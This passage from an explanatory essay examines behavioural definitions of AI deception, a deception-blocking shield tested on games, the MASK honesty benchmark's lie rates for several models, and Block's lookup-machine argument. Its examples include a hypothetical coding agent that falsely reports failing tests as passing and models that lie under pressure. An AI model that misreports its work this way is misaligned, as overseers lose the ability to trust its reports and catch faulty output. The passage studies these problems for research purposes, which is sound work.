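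Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate matching definitions of belief and deception from earlier work by Ward and three co-authors. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. One agent deceives another about a claim if:

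1. it intentionally causes the other's decision;
2. the other falsely believes the claim;
3. it does not believe the claim itself.

The weak army meets all three conditions. It defends to influence the enemy's decision, the enemy acts as though it had seen a strong army, and the army doesn't act on any belief that it is strong.

We can now return to the coding agents. Imagine rerunning each one with a single change. In one rerun, the prompt states plainly that three tests failed. In the other, the manager has promised to accept the work whatever the report says. The guesser splits into two cases, depending on whether it would have passed on bad news:

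| Agent | Failures stated plainly | Acceptance promised | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreader | Reports them | Still reports success | No deception |
| Liar | Still reports success | Reports the failures | Deception |
| Guesser who would pass on bad news | Reports them | Still reports success | No deception |
| Guesser who would claim success regardless | Still reports success | Admits that it never looked | Deception |

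The definition separates the liar from the misreader, as we wanted, without referring to what goes on inside either of them. It also explains the uncertainty about the guesser, because there are two kinds. A guesser that would have reported bad news was acting on an assumption, however careless, while one that would have withheld it didn't care whether its report was true.

Some results of the behavioural definition are harder to accept. Imagine an agent that ends every job with "All tests passed", out of habit, whatever the log shows and whatever the manager promises. Since its report doesn't depend on either, the agent has no intention to influence her under this definition, and so doesn't deceive anyone, however many people it misleads. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that a very broad range of systems can have intentions under this definition. A thermostat that turns off the heating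 once the room is warm would seem to be one of them.

### From inner states to runs that never happened

These definitions are behavioural because they pass the replacement test. But the verdict on a single sentence now depends on what the agent would have written in other circumstances, and so on its whole policy. Shields and monitors can't detect this hypothetical behaviour, just as they can't detect the agent's beliefs. The firm can learn about it more easily than about beliefs, because it can carry out some of the reruns, though the agent might recognise them as tests.

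Sahbane and colleagues built a shield against deception. It starts with a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better one only after checking the new policy for deception in every possible setting. They tried it on the war game and on a second game, in which one player sees a number and signals it to another, who has to bet on it. In a tenth of the rounds, the signaller gains more if the bet is wrong. The agents learned to deceive in both games without the shield, but learned the best honest policy with it.

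A rival method stopped the signaller from influencing the other player during training. That also prevented deception, but in the second game the signaller learned nothing useful, because influencing the other player was its only way to score. The shield's finer distinction therefore helped, but the second game has only six settings to check. Sahbane and colleagues expect checking every setting to become impractical in larger problems, where one might have to test a sample instead.

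Testers can usually try only a few changes with real systems. Ward and colleagues apply their definition to *CoinRun* using earlier experiments. When researchers put the coin in front of the original agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

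In another test, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change fits the view that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical attention.

GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The added sentence guaranteed the user's knowledge and changed GPT-4's behaviour, so on a simple reading of the definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. This is harder to accept than the previous result, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the example resembles that of Louis and the pedestrian. Or it may have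 recognised the instructions from the start, and the mention of C-4 changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

The added sentence fixed an outcome, but it also gave GPT-4 a clue about the text. A tester could try to separate these effects, for example by naming the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. But each new test needs an assumption about how the model understands the situation. Ward and colleagues also say it is unclear how far language models fit their picture of an agent that responds optimally to every change.

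### How researchers measure what a model believes

Honesty benchmarks already use comparisons of this kind on a large scale. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that repeats a common misconception is inaccurate, but it isn't lying if it believes the misconception. Tests that score only whether answers are true therefore make knowledgeable models look honest.

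MASK contains about 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5% in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement.
2. In separate, neutral prompts, the researchers ask the model about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent.
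3. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the answers.

The benchmark counts a model's statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives to neutral questions. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark classifies the model as having "no belief", so it can't have lied. Evasive replies under pressure don't count as lies either. In one group of examples, the instructions supply the facts, so the researchers skip the neutral questions.

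Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available in early 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. Among the leading models whose scores they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of cases) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). None of the leading models they compared was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. In a set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

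Two checks suggest that the method mostly measures what it should. Hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest.

Suppose we used the same method on the coding agents, giving each a fresh copy of what it had read and asking neutrally how many tests had failed. If the misreader made the same mistake again, it would say none, so its report would count as honest but inaccurate. The liar would say three, so its report would count as a lie. The guesser has no results to go on, so its answers would probably vary, and the benchmark would record neither a belief nor a lie. That follows the traditional definition of lying, but a developer who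 trained a model only to score well on such a test would have little reason to stop it from guessing.

The benchmark also measures belief more directly than intent. Ren and colleagues wrote the situations so that a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, but they don't separately check whether the model intends to mislead. Some prompts encourage the model to give a false account, so a "lie" may partly reflect obedience to instructions. The benchmark doesn't test for omissions or for true but misleading statements. If a model gives the same false answer to the neutral questions, Ren and colleagues count that answer as its belief. Probes of the model's activations could provide a separate check, though probes also make errors.

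So far, access to a model's internals has been more useful here for changing the model than for judging it. Ren and colleagues trained two small Llama 2 models to make their internal activations more like those that honest prompts produce. This raised the models' honesty scores by 6.6 and 13.1 percentage points. Instructing the same models to be honest raised the scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points, and neither method eliminated lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also uses MASK in work on steering activations. Researchers doing this kind of work change the model's internals but still measure success by what the model writes.

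### A machine that looks up its answers

So far we have assumed that if two agents would behave alike in every situation, they have the same beliefs and intentions. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known argument against a similar assumption about intelligence.

Block imagines a machine that has to hold a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in that time, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. They might model its replies on somebody's Aunt Bertha. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

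This machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so we couldn't always tell whether it is intelligent even if we knew the system's complete policy.

Block rejects the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to its makers. He argues that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, whereas if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. He compares the lookup machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant but are not evidence of his ability.

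The argument also does not require all thinkers to work as humans do. Block accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds processed information quite differently from ours. He rules out only processing as poor as a search through a list.

The main opposition comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role. Block describes some functionalists who would still regard a close friend as intelligent if they learned that he was run by a crowd of tiny operators imitating the organisation of a human mind. They think internal differences matter only if they affect actual or potential behaviour. By the same reasoning, the lookup machine would be intelligent.

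Functionalists don't have to go that far. *Troubles with Functionalism* describes the simplest version of their theory, in which mental states are the states of an abstract machine, defined by a table that also specifies its inputs and outputs. A functionalist can therefore require the right organisation between input and output. In an ordinary liar, a single belief that three tests failed might affect the report, the next repair and the answer to a later question. The lookup machine has a separate entry for each of these and nothing that connects them. On this version of functionalism, what matters is how a system's internal states are related, whatever the system is made of.

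Nobody could build a complete lookup machine. Hilbert estimates that GPT-4 could receive about 10⁶⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of the maximum length, and the universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real agent that copes with a wide range of situations must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations, so its behaviour is some evidence of how it is organised internally. But Block's argument is about what intelligence is, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone could build the machine.

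If we extend Block's argument from intelligence to lying, a lookup machine could match the liar's behaviour in the original run and in every rerun. It would deceive the manager according to the behavioural definition. Someone who agreed with Block could deny that the machine believed anything, and so deny that it lied. If anyone lied, it would be whoever wrote the entry the machine used.

This changes whom the manager should blame, but it gives her no reason to exempt the machine from a rule about false reports. Either way, she would have released the same faulty software unless she had compared the report with the log.
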